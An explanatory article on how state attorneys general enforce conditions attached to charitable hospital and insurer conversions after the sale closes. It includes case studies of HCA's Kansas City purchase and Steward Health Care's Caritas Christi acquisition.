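# Enforcing the conditions on charitable conversions after the deal closes

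## What a conversion condition is and who can enforce it

A conversion is a transaction that moves a charity's assets or business into for-profit ownership or a for-profit form. For example, a nonprofit hospital might sell its buildings and operations to a commercial chain, or a nonprofit health insurer might become a company with shareholders. Some state statutes also apply the term to later changes of owner. In many states the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, reviews conversions and often allows them subject to conditions. A condition is an obligation that the attorney general attaches to approving, or not opposing, a conversion. The new owner might have to keep the emergency department open for ten years, or provide a set amount of free treatment each year to patients who cannot pay.

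Whether the obligation is met depends on who checks compliance, who can sue over it and what a judge can order. These vary by state, and even more by the kind of legal document that contains the obligation.

### Why the attorney general reviews the deal

When managers misuse a business's assets, its shareholders lose money and can sue. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are the public at large. Neither donors nor beneficiaries have automatic standing (the legal right to bring a case) against the people who run it, as Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016) point out in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, a survey of American charity regulators. English law made enforcement the job of the attorney general, who represented the Crown in the court of chancery. American states largely inherited this arrangement, and in 1844 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Vidal v.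 Girard's Executors* that courts could enforce charitable trusts even without a statute.

That inherited authority has limits that matter after a sale. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a handbook chapter by two assistant attorneys general, quotes the legal scholar Marion Fremont-Smith, who says the duty to supervise a charity does not include "a right to direct either the day-to-day affairs of the charity" or the action of the court. The stronger powers the chapter lists, such as removing directors, asking for a receiver or seeking dissolution, come from statutes on nonprofit corporations, and a commercial hospital chain is not a nonprofit corporation. When a chain buys a hospital, the charitable asset becomes the money from the sale, and the attorney general's traditional authority applies to that money. Any control over the hospital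 itself has to come from somewhere else, in practice usually the conditions.

### The power to refuse

California's attorney general has considerable leverage before a conversion closes. Under the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that runs a health facility must notify the attorney general and obtain written consent before it agrees to transfer a material amount of its assets to a for-profit buyer. The attorney general has 90 days to decide, with one possible 45-day extension, and must hold at least one public meeting in the county where the facility is located. The attorney general may consent, consent with conditions or refuse, and may consider any relevant factor, including the fairness of the price, the use of the proceeds and the effect on local access to care.

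Connecticut leaves its attorney general less discretion. *Sale of nonprofit hospitals*, a section of the Connecticut General Statutes (2016), requires the attorney general to deny an application if, among other grounds, the hospital will not receive fair market value, its board did not take due care in choosing the buyer, or someone failed to disclose a conflict of interest. Many other states do not even require charities to notify the attorney general of a sale of assets. Lott and colleagues found such a rule in only about a third of the 44 attorney general offices they reviewed.

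While an application is pending, the buyer and seller have good reason to accept conditions they would never have volunteered. Delay hurts them because financing offers expire, staff leave, and a struggling hospital keeps losing money. The attorney general can also refuse the application, and the parties would then have to challenge the refusal in court.

Once the deal closes, the buyer holds the hospital, the seller has its money, and the attorney general can no longer refuse consent. If the owner breaks a condition by shutting a ward, the attorney general has to find out, file suit, carry the burden of proof and wait for a ruling while the ward stays shut. The attorney general may not regain the power to refuse when the hospital is next sold. California's consent requirement applies to nonprofit sellers, so a for-profit owner that resells the hospital does not need consent under the same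 sections. An attorney general who cares who the next owner is has to address resale in the original conditions.

### What the conditions usually require

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Surviving the AG Conversion Process*, drew up a list of what most buyers of California's nonprofit hospitals could expect, typically for five to ten years after the sale:

- keep the facility running as a general acute care hospital, with specialties that the attorney general considers essential, such as emergency medicine, oncology or women's health;
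- provide a minimum amount of charity care (hospital treatment free or at a reduced price for patients who cannot pay) and of other community benefits;
- stay in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and Medi-Cal, California's programme for people on low incomes;
- make the capital investments that the buyer promised in the sale contract;
- send the attorney general a compliance report every year.

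Attorneys general also use conditions that bar the buyer from reselling the hospital for a few years and that reserve seats on the new company's board for the former charity or the local community.

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. It is easy to verify whether a hospital takes part in Medicare. A capital commitment has a dollar figure, although the owner and the state can still argue over whether a replacement boiler counts as investment. A duty to "continue" oncology is harder to check, because an owner that cuts a full department down to a clinic on two afternoons a week can claim to have continued it. Reserved board seats are easy to verify but may achieve little, since the other directors can outvote the people who hold them.

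The annual report is also weak because the owner writes it. One answer is an independent monitor, an outside firm that checks whether the buyer meets its obligations and reports to the state. The California Corporations Code allows the attorney general to hire experts for this and to bill whichever corporation has to comply, the seller or the buyer. If both parties are nonprofits, the right to reimbursement ends two years after the period specified in the conditions. The provision for sales to for-profit buyers has no such limit.

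### Four legal forms

A promise to keep a maternity ward open can appear in a statutory approval decision, the purchase agreement, a court order or a negotiated agreement with the regulator. Even if the wording were identical, enforcement would differ depending on which of these contained the promise.

The attorney general makes the statutory approval decision and can sue to enforce it without having signed a contract with the buyer, but has to prove that the approval contained the condition and that the owner broke it. In California, the Corporations Code then entitles the attorney general to specific performance (a court order to comply), an injunction and any other equitable remedies the court thinks appropriate, as well as legal fees and the cost of remedying each violation. Legislators added this section in 2017, about two decades after the consent requirement. Ordinarily, a claimant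 who wants specific performance has to persuade the judge that money would not be an adequate substitute, but an express entitlement seems to remove most of that burden. The hospital-sale provisions set no fixed fine. The attorney general keeps any other legal remedies, but under these provisions alone, an owner that closes a loss-making ward risks only an order to do what it already owed, plus the state's costs. That may not deter an owner who is losing millions on the ward each year.

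By default, only the parties to a purchase agreement, the contract of sale between the charity and the buyer, can sue to enforce it. After the sale, the charity may have no hospital, few staff and plans to dissolve, so some deals give the right to enforce to a conversion foundation, a charity that receives the sale proceeds. The attorney general cannot sue under the contract unless its terms say otherwise. Whoever sues has to prove a valid contract and a breach and, to get damages, a loss of a specific amount. If the buyer provides less charity care than it promised, the harm falls on patients, and the foundation may struggle to show that it lost money itself. These contracts can also require only "reasonable efforts" or give the buyer time to cure a breach, and then the case depends on what the buyer tried to do.

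Drafters can combine the two forms. The California condition requiring the buyer to honour the capital commitments in its sale contract does this by giving the attorney general their own right to enforce a promise the buyer made to the seller.

A condition becomes part of a court order when a judge includes it in approving the transaction, or when the parties settle a lawsuit and the judge enters their settlement as a judgment. The attorney general, or another party to the case, can then enforce the condition by filing a motion in the same court, without starting a new lawsuit. The court can hold the owner in contempt, which it cannot do for breach of an ordinary contract. The party filing the motion has to show that the order was clear and that the owner knew of it and disobeyed it. Judges tend to apply the clarity requirement strictly and often ask for stronger proof than in an ordinary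 civil case, so vague drafting hurts the state more in a court order than in any other kind of condition.

The last form is a negotiated agreement, in which the charity or the new company makes commitments and the attorney general in return does not oppose the deal or drops a claim. One example is the memorandum of understanding that the nonprofit behind OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The attorney general can sue as a party to the agreement and has to prove that it is binding and that the other side broke it, but normally does not have to prove the original complaint. The court's powers depend heavily on whether anyone filed the agreement with it. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), an article by ten state and federal charity regulators, describes settlements in which an organisation formally assures the state that it will comply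 with the law. The state often files these with a court that keeps jurisdiction over later violations. An unfiled agreement is closer to an ordinary contract, because the state has to win a lawsuit first and can ask for contempt only if the company then ignores the judgment. The law professor Mayer, in *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, proposes requiring attorneys general to submit all their negotiated settlements to state courts for approval.

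Patients, nurses and town councils usually have no claim of their own under any of the four forms, unless a contract or statute gives them one. The law has loosened slightly for charitable trusts. Carlson and Calder note that some courts now hear claims from people with a sufficiently significant interest in the trust. The attorney general must still be a party to such a case. Mayer would also let substantial donors enforce the explicit written terms of large gifts, but this would not help a neighbour who relied on the emergency room.

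### What a court can order

Several remedies have come up already. The main ones, along with one protection that the parties have to set up in advance, are these:

- An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary one while the case is pending, which matters most when the owner has already announced a closure date.
- Specific performance is an order to carry out a promise instead of paying for having broken it. Judges have traditionally been wary of granting it where they would have to supervise the work for years, and running a hospital department is that sort of work.
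- Damages are money that compensates the claimant for a proven loss.
- A civil penalty is a sum that goes to the state without any proof of loss. It needs a statute that authorises it. Atkins and colleagues report that many states have such statutes for charity fraud, which does not mean that they cover a broken hospital condition.
- Contempt is the court's sanction for disobeying its order, often a fine that grows each day until the owner complies.
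- Receivership puts a person whom the court appoints in charge of a failing business in place of its owner. The receiver can stop an owner from stripping the hospital, but still has to find the cash for wages.
- Escrow is the protection that comes before any breach. A third party holds money and releases it only on agreed terms, so that it is there if the owner defaults.

Apart from escrow, nearly every remedy on the list works best against an owner who has money. A judge can order an insolvent company to keep its surgeons, but the company must still find the money to pay them, and bankruptcy adds further problems.

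People in the affected town might first think of cancelling the sale. Courts can rescind a transaction in some circumstances, but they rarely do so once a sale has closed, mostly for practical reasons. Rescission is supposed to put both sides back where they started, which is often impossible after a hospital sale. The seller has used the proceeds to pay off its bondholders or has passed them to a foundation that has begun to make grants. New lenders, who did nothing wrong, hold mortgages on the buildings. The licence, insurance contracts and payroll have moved to the buyer. The charity also often sold because it could not afford to run the hospital, so returning it might close it faster than the breach would. A judge who can order the owner to reopen a ward will generally prefer that to rescinding the sale.

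### Why insurers are easier

These remedies matter more when more of the bargain is still outstanding after closing. In a hypothetical hospital deal, the buyer pays $100 million at closing and promises to invest another $60 million over five years and to provide emergency care for ten. After closing, more than a third of the $160 million headline value is still only a promise, and that figure doesn't include the value of the emergency care.

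Insurer conversions usually look different, because an insurer has no wards to close and most of its charitable value lies in what the business is worth. The regulator can have that value paid to a foundation at closing, in cash or in shares. When Blue Cross of California completed its conversion in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received roughly $3 billion between them in cash and in shares of the for-profit successor, WellPoint. After that, how WellPoint ran its business affected the public's claim only through the share price, so the timing and terms of selling the shares mattered. The remaining task was to see that the two foundations spent their money on health in California, which is ordinary supervision that attorneys general have always had the authority to carry out.

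Part of a hospital deal can also work this way. Connecticut's statute generally requires a sum equal to the hospital's fair market value to be used for health care purposes by recipients whom a court selects and who have no ties to the seller or the buyer. This requirement secures the money but does nothing to keep the maternity ward open.

### Who is there to enforce

Enforcing the conditions depends on someone in the attorney general's office having time to read the annual reports. The best national count of staff comes from Lott and colleagues, who surveyed state charity offices in 2013 and 2014 for Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute. They found about 355 lawyers and support staff in 48 jurisdictions. That averages a little over seven per jurisdiction, but a few large offices account for much of the total. In 31 percent of the jurisdictions, the staff amounted to less than one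 full-time position, and only 19 percent had ten or more.

Even these figures overstate the number of people who monitor hospital conditions, because they cover all charity work. Of the 39 offices interviewed, 62 percent named fundraising abuses among their most common areas of enforcement, 36 percent named governance and 36 percent named trusts. However, most attorneys general can borrow lawyers from their consumer protection, antitrust or bankruptcy teams. The survey also found that offices leaned towards informal methods, with 98 percent reporting that they used correspondence and 79 percent formal litigation such as injunctions, although the researchers did not count how often offices used either.

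The numbers are more than a decade old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count. The publications on the Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* page, which run into 2026, include no later national staffing survey. A 2018 Urban Institute analysis, *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*, used the existing data to suggest that resources might be an important correlate of enforcement activity, but cautioned that the data did not measure how much enforcement took place. In 2025, Atkins and colleagues gave no new total but described state resources for oversight as largely static, while the federal tax authority had recognised more than 300,000 new charities in four years. They write that some states have only one attorney working on charities, and less than full time. They single out hospital consolidations as a strain on small offices,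 because one deal can involve hundreds of millions of dollars and the state needs outside experts to assess it.

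## Health Midwest and HCA in Kansas City: a foundation sues on the sale contract

In Kansas City, a conversion foundation had the right to enforce the buyer's promises. It sued HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, over money HCA had promised to invest after buying a group of nonprofit hospitals in 2003. HCA paid $160 million to settle in 2017.

### The sale and the promises

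The seller, Health Midwest, was a nonprofit that owned nine hospitals in and around Kansas City, on both sides of the Missouri-Kansas border. Its losses were growing and it had too much debt to borrow more. According to Health Capital Topics' *HCA Hit with $400 Million Judgment by Missouri Court*, it could afford $25 million of capital spending but needed more than $100 million. In August 2002 its advisers invited bids and asked each bidder to state its price, how much it would invest after the sale, and its position on a list of promises about services. HCA won with a bid of $1.125 billion. Tenet, another for-profit chain, bid $982 million.

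*Health Midwest v. Kline* (2003), a District Court of Kansas ruling on whether the sale could go ahead, lists HCA's promises. HCA would keep three hospitals in the urban core open for three years. It could close others in that time only if it offered much the same care within eight miles. For ten years it would stay in Medicare and Medicaid and provide at least as much charity and other uncompensated care, in dollars, as Health Midwest had in the 12 months before the sale closed. It would also invest $450 million and report on its compliance every year.

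These promises came out of the auction, and neither attorney general wrote them. Four days after signing the purchase agreement, Health Midwest sued the attorneys general of both states to contest their authority over the deal. Kansas's attorney general, Phill Kline, argued that Health Midwest should have secured more charity care from HCA. The Kansas judge called this a disagreement over contract terms and would not interfere with the board's business judgment.

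Missouri's attorney general, Jay Nixon, achieved more by settling. In the July 2003 settlement, Health Midwest agreed to create the Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City (now the Health Forward Foundation) and give it 80 percent of the net proceeds. A second foundation, REACH, received the other 20 percent for Kansas. Nixon also reserved the right to monitor HCA's compliance and seek to enforce its obligations, although the Health Care Foundation, not Nixon, eventually sued.

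### How the foundation got standing

The foundation's right to sue came from a separate agreement that HCA's subsidiary signed in February 2004, almost a year after closing. Under that agreement, the foundation took on Health Midwest's obligations, including a ten-year ban on competing with HCA, but expressly did not receive Health Midwest's rights. A later paragraph, however, entitled each party to specific performance of the purchase agreement.

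HCA argued that the foundation had therefore acquired obligations but no rights it could enforce. Three judges of the Missouri Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition, LLC* (2017). They reasoned that because HCA had agreed that the foundation would receive money otherwise due to Health Midwest, the foundation could enforce the clauses that made the money due. The trial judge had also found that the foundation had a "special interest" in the promises, much like the interest that some courts now accept in charitable trust cases. The appeals court did not decide whether that interest would have been enough. The foundation would have been in a much weaker position without the paragraph on specific performance.

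### Four deadlines

HCA's capital spending commitment was unusually precise. HCA had to "spend or commit to spend" at least $300 million in the first two years after closing and at least $50 million in each of the next three. Anything above the minimum in one period counted towards later ones. If an annual report showed a shortfall for any period, HCA had to pay Health Midwest the difference immediately. HCA also had to actually spend the full $450 million within a reasonable time after the fifth anniversary of closing, or pay the difference. HCA formed a subsidiary to make the purchase and guaranteed all of the subsidiary's obligations.

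The arrangement was weak because the immediate payment depended on a report that HCA wrote. In its reports, HCA took credit for a lump sum that it intended to spend on "new hospitals" at an unspecified date. The foundation repeatedly asked for more detail, and in Health Forward Foundation's *Health Care Foundation Files Lawsuit Against HCA* it complained that the answers weren't detailed enough to show whether HCA had kept its promises. It sued in October 2009, eighteen months after the last of the four deadlines, and asked for an accounting, a declaration of what the contract meant and specific performance.

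### Whether a new hospital counts

HCA said in its defence that "we built two new hospitals" instead of just repairing old ones. LINC, a local community organisation, reprinted the statement in *Judge rules in favor of Health Care Foundation*. HCA put $343 million into the new hospitals, in the suburbs of Lee's Summit and Independence, and then closed the three older hospitals it had bought there.

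The trial judge, John Torrence, heard the evidence without a jury in 2011 and ruled for the foundation in January 2013. In his view, HCA had to spend the $450 million on the hospitals it had bought, because Health Midwest had sold them to get money into those buildings. He also relied on the clause's heading, "Capital Improvements", and wrote that "one cannot improve that which does not exist". His reliance on the heading was shaky, since another section of the purchase agreement gave headings no legal effect.

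The appeals court reversed Torrence on this point, and the contract's wording supports the reversal. The clause required "capital expenditures" as measured under HCA's accounting policies, which meant generally accepted accounting principles. Under those principles, the cost of a new building is a capital expenditure, as the foundation conceded. The clause also barred new construction from "materially detract[ing]" from necessary work on the existing hospitals, so the parties expected HCA to build. Torrence had already found that the new hospitals did not detract from the old ones and that HCA had left no necessary improvement undone.

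HCA was right about its main argument but still lost because it built the hospitals too late. It finished both in 2007. By the first deadline, 31 March 2005, it had spent $22.9 million on Lee's Summit and made a firm commitment of $12.1 million to Independence. HCA argued that the plans in its annual reports were also commitments, but the judges held that an intention to spend money someday was not a commitment under the accounting rules adopted in the contract.

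HCA also argued that, because it had spent more than $450 million within five years, making it pay for missing an interim date was a penalty, which courts refuse to enforce. The judges answered that investment by set dates was part of what Health Midwest had received in exchange for its hospitals, so a shortfall was an unpaid part of the price. If only the five-year total had mattered, there would have been no reason to write four deadlines into the contract. One can still have some sympathy for HCA, which spent the whole sum and then owed a large part of it again for being about two years late.

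### From $434 million to $160 million

The two readings of the contract produced these shortfalls, in millions of dollars:

| Period, April to March | Promised | Shortfall if new hospitals do not count | Shortfall after the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 300.0 | 200.8 | 165.7 |
| 2005–2006 | 50.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2006–2007 | 50.0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2007–2008 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Total | 450.0 | 239.4 | 165.7 |

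On Torrence's reading, HCA got credit for about $211 million of the $450 million. He reached the shortfall in two steps. In 2013 he awarded $161.9 million, the least HCA could owe, and ordered an accounting under a special master, a court-appointed expert who works through complicated questions. During the accounting, the two sides agreed on another $77.5 million, though HCA kept its right to argue on appeal that the new hospitals should count.

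In December 2015 Torrence added $167.1 million in interest on the shortfall. He charged 9 percent a year, compounded, from the day the foundation sued, and over six years this increased the debt by about 70 percent. Legal fees and costs, with interest, added another $27.2 million, bringing the total to $433.7 million.

The appeals court cut this by more than half in January 2017. It reduced the first period's shortfall by the $35.1 million that HCA had spent or committed on the new hospitals by March 2005. It eliminated the later shortfalls because by January 2006 HCA had committed far more than those amounts to Lee's Summit. The judges also struck out the interest from before the judgment. They said nobody could readily have worked out what HCA owed when the foundation sued, as the need for a special master proved. Compound interest required a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to put someone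 else's interests first, as a trustee must), and HCA was only the other party to a contract. That left $165.7 million plus $22.3 million in fees and costs, or about $188 million, with simple interest of 9 percent from December 2015.

Two weeks later the parties settled for $160 million, according to *Kansas City Health Care Foundation, HCA Settle Litigation For $160 Million* (2017) by KCUR, a local radio station that receives funding from the foundation. Interest had added roughly $19 million by then, so the foundation gave up a little under a quarter of what the court had said it was owed. In return it avoided the risk and delay of a further appeal to the Missouri Supreme Court.

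### Charity care

The promise to treat poor patients was larger than the capital promise, but the foundation recovered far less on it. Sources disagree on how large the promise was. The Kansas judge put it at $50 million a year for ten years, or $500 million. The foundation put it at over $300 million when it announced its lawsuit, while KCUR (2015) reported at least $653 million, which covered charity and other uncompensated care.

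Some of this confusion came from the benchmark. HCA was supposed to match what Health Midwest had provided in the year before closing, but it calculated its own benchmark without using Health Midwest's records. Torrence found HCA's reports internally inconsistent, and some of its public statements gave different charity care figures from the reports. Fierce Healthcare's *HCA to pay $162M for broken promises in merger deal* quotes his finding of "multiple instances of double counting". The evidence did not allow him to find that HCA had fallen short by any particular amount. He ordered an accounting of the charity care as well.

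HCA maintained that it had provided more than it promised. In February 2015 it settled this part of the case for $15 million, about 2 percent of the $653 million. The settlement doesn't show whether HCA had kept its promise, and no court had reason to decide that afterward.

A fixed dollar amount also loses value as prices rise. Before the sale closed, KFF Health News reported that Irene Cumming, who ran the University of Kansas's hospital, had warned that the promise ignored medical inflation. If hospital costs rose 4 percent a year, $50 million of care at the end of the ten years would be worth about $34 million at the prices of the year before the sale.

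### Why the capital claim succeeded

Once the accounting was done, a court could subtract what HCA had spent by a given date from what it had promised to spend by then. The contract said what should happen to the difference, so the foundation did not have to prove that it or anyone else had lost money. HCA argued on appeal that the foundation had shown no loss, and the judges replied that a suit for specific performance did not require one. A loss would have been hard for the foundation to prove, because Torrence had found that the old hospitals had received all the improvements they needed.

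The purchase agreement had no such formula for charity care. Health Midwest could in principle claim the "monetary damages suffered by the community", an unusually generous phrase, but someone would still have had to estimate them. Damages are even harder to estimate when the promise was to maintain a service. HCA's later purchase in Asheville showed this when it led to the dispute over cancer care described in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Steins Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023).

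HCA could also afford the settlement. It made $920 million in profit in the last quarter of 2016, and the settlement equaled about 16 days of profit at that rate.

The foundation could afford more than seven years of litigation because the sale had given it hundreds of millions of dollars. Its legal fees came to about $21 million, which it recovered only because it won. Most state charity offices would struggle to commit that much to one case. Besides money and a right to sue, enforcement required a board that wanted to use them. REACH had signed the same agreement as the foundation, but it stayed out of the lawsuit and in 2011 gave up any claim to a share of the winnings.

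### What the money could not do

HCA settled almost twelve years after missing the first deadline. The delay before the judgment also made the debt cheaper, because the appeals court had removed the interest for that period. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $165.7 million in December 2015 was worth about $98 million in March 2005.

The payment went to the foundation, not into hospitals. The foundation then had about $700 million in assets and was giving away about $20 million a year. Its priorities for 2017 included healthy eating, tobacco prevention and oral health. These may well be good uses, but they differ from what HCA had promised. Someone who needed treatment in 2005 got nothing from the settlement, and the money could not reopen the hospitals HCA had closed, including Baptist Lutheran, one of the three in the urban core that HCA had agreed to keep open for just three years.

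Someone would have had to go to court by early 2005, with evidence that HCA was behind, to get the investment made on time. The main source of that evidence was HCA's own annual report, in which HCA counted hospitals it had not yet built.

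## Steward Health Care in Massachusetts: the monitoring period ran out

When Steward Health Care bought six Catholic hospitals in Massachusetts in November 2010, the state arranged for the attorney general's office to monitor the company for five years, at Steward's expense, rather than rely only on the buyer's own reports. In its final report, in December 2015, the office found that Steward had kept most of its promises. Nine months later, Steward agreed to a sale-leaseback, in which a company sells its buildings and rents them back. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 and closed two hospitals that August.

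### A price with no cash left over

The seller, Caritas Christi, was a nonprofit that the Roman Catholic Archdiocese of Boston had controlled until 2008. It had old buildings, heavy debts and a badly underfunded pension plan. In 2009 its consultants expected it to run out of cash within about three years under four of the five scenarios they tested. Two national Catholic chains had considered taking it over in 2007 and decided against it. A Massachusetts charity may sell its hospitals to a for-profit buyer only if continuing as a charity is impossible or impracticable. The *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) explains why Attorney General Martha Coakley accepted that Caritas met this standard.

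The private equity firm Cerberus set up Steward to make the purchase. Almost all of the price of about $495 million consisted of taking over the pensions of some 13,000 current and former employees and paying off Caritas's debts. That left nothing to endow a conversion foundation like the one that sued HCA. Some members of the public asked Coakley to make Steward fund local foundations anyway. She refused, partly because a price high enough to pay for them would have suggested that Caritas could have survived on its own. Caritas was going to wind up its affairs, so her office took over enforcing the promises.

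The sale also needed the approval of the Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court. Caritas Christi asked it for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on whether it could lawfully sell. Justice Francis Spina held a hearing and approved the sale on 29 October 2010, according to WBUR's *Mass. Court Approves Sale Of Caritas Hospitals* (2010). The Boston radio station valued the deal at $895 million, which matches the $495 million price plus $400 million that Steward had promised to invest.

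The obligation to keep a hospital open was in the purchase agreement, since a declaratory judgment does not by itself order the buyer to do so. Coakley drew up a separate enforcement agreement that let her office sue over ten of the purchase agreement's provisions. In the draft she published, Steward conceded that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the attorney general would be entitled to specific performance, which is about as strong a remedy as a contract can provide.

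The guarantees were weaker than in Kansas City, where HCA had guaranteed everything its subsidiary promised. In Massachusetts the guarantors were Steward's own subsidiaries, and Cerberus was not among them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office acknowledged that Cerberus had no direct legal obligation to support Steward. The office relied instead on Cerberus wanting to protect the hundreds of millions of dollars it was about to invest.

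### How long each promise lasted

In 2011 Steward also bought two other nonprofit hospitals, Morton Hospital in Taunton and Quincy Medical Center, on similar terms. The main obligations ran as follows:

| Promise | Term | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Caritas: keep all six hospitals and their psychiatric beds open | 3 years, then 2 more with exceptions | November 2015 |
| Caritas: no sale of the system or a hospital, no share listing, no borrowing to pay dividends | 3 years | November 2013 |
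| Caritas: invest $400 million | 4 years | November 2014 |
| Caritas: keep community programmes at their 2009 level | 3 years | End of 2012, by the office's count |
| Caritas: state monitoring | 5 years | November 2015 |
| Morton: keep an acute care hospital open | 10 years | October 2021 |
| Quincy: keep an acute care hospital open | 10 years, with a possible earlier exit | October 2021 |

In the fourth and fifth years, exceptions in the Caritas deal allowed Steward to close a hospital that had lost money for two consecutive years, after an eighteen-month review and six months' notice.

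Coakley's office announced the terms in a press release, *AG Coakley Restructures Deal with Steward as Part of Office's Review*, which promised "unprecedented oversight" of the chain. But people had asked for more at the public hearings and in written comments. They wanted Steward to keep the hospitals open for up to ten years, and some wanted the ban on selling to last seven.

Coakley refused partly because an unbreakable promise to all six hospitals could make the whole system fail for the sake of one or two. She also argued that a buyer that took on more risk would want to give less elsewhere, for example by investing less. Both arguments are reasonable. She added that nonprofit and public owners had closed Massachusetts hospitals too, so she had no basis for stricter rules on a for-profit owner. This is less convincing for the ban on selling, because a charity that sells its buildings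 has to keep the proceeds for charitable purposes, while a private owner can pay them out to investors. She deferred on that ban to Caritas's board, which had asked for three years and had found no other bidder willing to agree to it.

### What the monitors could see

At closing, Steward paid $1 million to the attorney general and $500,000 to the state's Department of Public Health for the monitoring. The attorney general's office published *Interim Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2013) and then the final *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015). The office examined whether Steward was complying with the purchase agreements and how the takeover had affected prices, patients and Steward's finances.

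Steward mostly complied with the conditions. By 5 November 2014, a day before the deadline, it had spent or committed $423 million at the former Caritas hospitals, more than the $400 million it had promised. All six hospitals were still open and still had their psychiatric beds. Steward's prices remained low to moderate for the area, and the Caritas pensions, which had no federal insurance before the sale, were now federally insured.

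The monitors did more checking than anyone did in the early years of the HCA deal. At Quincy, for example, Steward counted a $38 million "payment to make creditors whole" towards its capital spending. The office recalculated the total without it and found that Steward had still spent enough. But much of the evidence again came from the owner. For job offers at the Caritas hospitals and Morton, the office relied only on Steward's statement that it had complied and the absence of any report to the contrary. At Quincy, two senior executives did accuse Steward of breaking its promise on jobs, and their case was still before a federal appeals court when the final report came out.

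Some promises were also loose enough that Steward could make sizeable cuts without breaking them. It had agreed to provide "at least substantially the same scope of services" at Morton, but the office found Steward in compliance even after it closed the inpatient children's unit and the home care service.

The financial half of the report was much more worrying. Steward's net loss grew from $33 million in 2012 to $78 million in 2014. Over the same two years, its cash fell from about ten days' worth of spending to just over two. Caritas had held 73 days' worth in September 2009. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because investors in for-profit chains dislike large idle balances. By the end of 2014, Steward's liabilities exceeded its assets by $185 million, partly because actuaries had changed how they valued the pensions. Its pension plans were $369 million short, and it would have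 to start paying down the largest of these shortfalls in 2016.

Cerberus had put in $245.9 million at the start and nothing since, and it had not taken out significant amounts. Steward had covered its losses and investments largely by borrowing, with its hospitals as security for the main loan.

The office had little data on outpatient care, so it judged Steward's effect on the market mainly from data on inpatients. It also could not fully trust the financial results of individual hospitals, because Steward decided how to divide costs among its units. In 2014 the hospitals' depreciation fell by about $31 million, while the parent company's rose by $34 million. The drop helped turn the hospitals' combined $18 million loss into a $14 million profit.

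Steward was also slow to give the state its audited accounts. By December 2014 regulators were fining it $1,000 a week and the total had reached $12,000, according to Running Hospital's *Enforcing AG's agreements with hospital systems* (2014), a blog post that drew on reporting by CommonWealth Magazine. Fines that small gave a chain with $1.8 billion in annual revenue little reason to comply. Steward had promised to cooperate with the attorney general's inquiries as fully as a charity would, according to the post. The attorney general's office got the 2014 accounts for its own report, but at the end of 2015, eight months after they were due, Steward still had not filed them with the state's health data agency.

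The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office wrote in that final report that "the most dire of these concerns have not come to pass", referring to fears raised in 2010, including a quick sale of the system's assets for profit. The office also warned that Steward might struggle to satisfy its lenders and investors. Both statements were fair at the time. However, the agreements did not require Steward to do anything about its finances. They set no minimum cash balance or general limit on debt, and by then they did not restrict the sale of the buildings.

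### Quincy Medical Center

Steward broke its most important promise during the monitoring period. It had bought Quincy Medical Center out of bankruptcy in October 2011 and agreed to run an acute care hospital there for ten years, with at least the same services. It could leave earlier if the hospital lost money for two consecutive years after its first three years under Steward, but it had to wait until the fifth anniversary and give at least eighteen months' notice. The attorney general's office later calculated that these terms would have allowed a closure in about October 2018.

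On 6 November 2014 Steward announced that it would close Quincy by the end of December, giving less than eight weeks' notice when state law alone required 90 days. Steward blamed its losses and the number of competing hospitals nearby, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Quincy Medical Center closure delayed, legal action looms*. Steward told the Associated Press that Quincy was losing $20 million a year. The office's figures support this, with an operating loss of $20.5 million in 2013 and $39 million in 2014, before the cost of closing the hospital. Inpatient numbers had fallen by 27 percent since 2010.

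Coakley's office replied in a letter on 18 November that the closure could violate the agreement. WBUR's *AG Hasn't Ruled Out Legal Action To Prevent Closure* (2014) reported that the office had not ruled out going to court but was also willing to discuss changing the agreement. Steward moved the date to 4 February to comply with the notice law. On 23 December the Department of Public Health approved the closure plan, and Steward closed the hospital on 26 December after all, but kept an emergency room open in the building.

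The two sides settled on 14 January 2015. The attorney general gave up the promise to keep the hospital open, and Steward agreed to:

- run the emergency room until the end of 2016, although it could leave after a year if state health officials found too little demand;
- provide urgent care, primary care and some specialists in Quincy until October 2018;
- maintain charity care and community programmes until the same date;
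- pay to move a clinic for military veterans out of the old hospital.

Steward could not lawfully have closed the hospital before October 2018, so the settlement in effect replaced an acute care hospital with outpatient services until then. The Boston Globe's *MA attorney general requires Steward to maintain Quincy emergency room* (2015) noted that Steward paid no penalty for the closure itself. It faced a fine of up to $30,000 a month if it shut the emergency room too soon. Even the first year of emergency care wasn't much of a concession, because Steward had already agreed to it in December, when it announced the new service in *24-Hour Satellite Emergency Department to Open on December 27*.

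Steward saved roughly $75 million by closing about 45 months early, based on its own figure of $20 million a year. HCA had to pay in Kansas City because its contract made any investment shortfall a debt. The Caritas agreement had a similar clause, under which Steward would donate any capital shortfall to a charity chosen by the attorney general. But the published terms required no such payment for closing a hospital early. Steward exceeded its five-year capital target of $34 million at Quincy before closing the hospital.

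Coakley could still have asked a judge to enforce the promise. Her office did not explain in detail why it settled, but it cited the falling number of patients, Quincy's financial distress and the health department's approval. One likely difficulty was that the judge would have had to order Steward to staff a failing hospital for almost four more years, after another state agency had approved its closure. Patients and nurses also tend to leave once they hear that a hospital is closing, so an order to keep it open became less useful with each week of negotiation, and the best time to sue was probably November.

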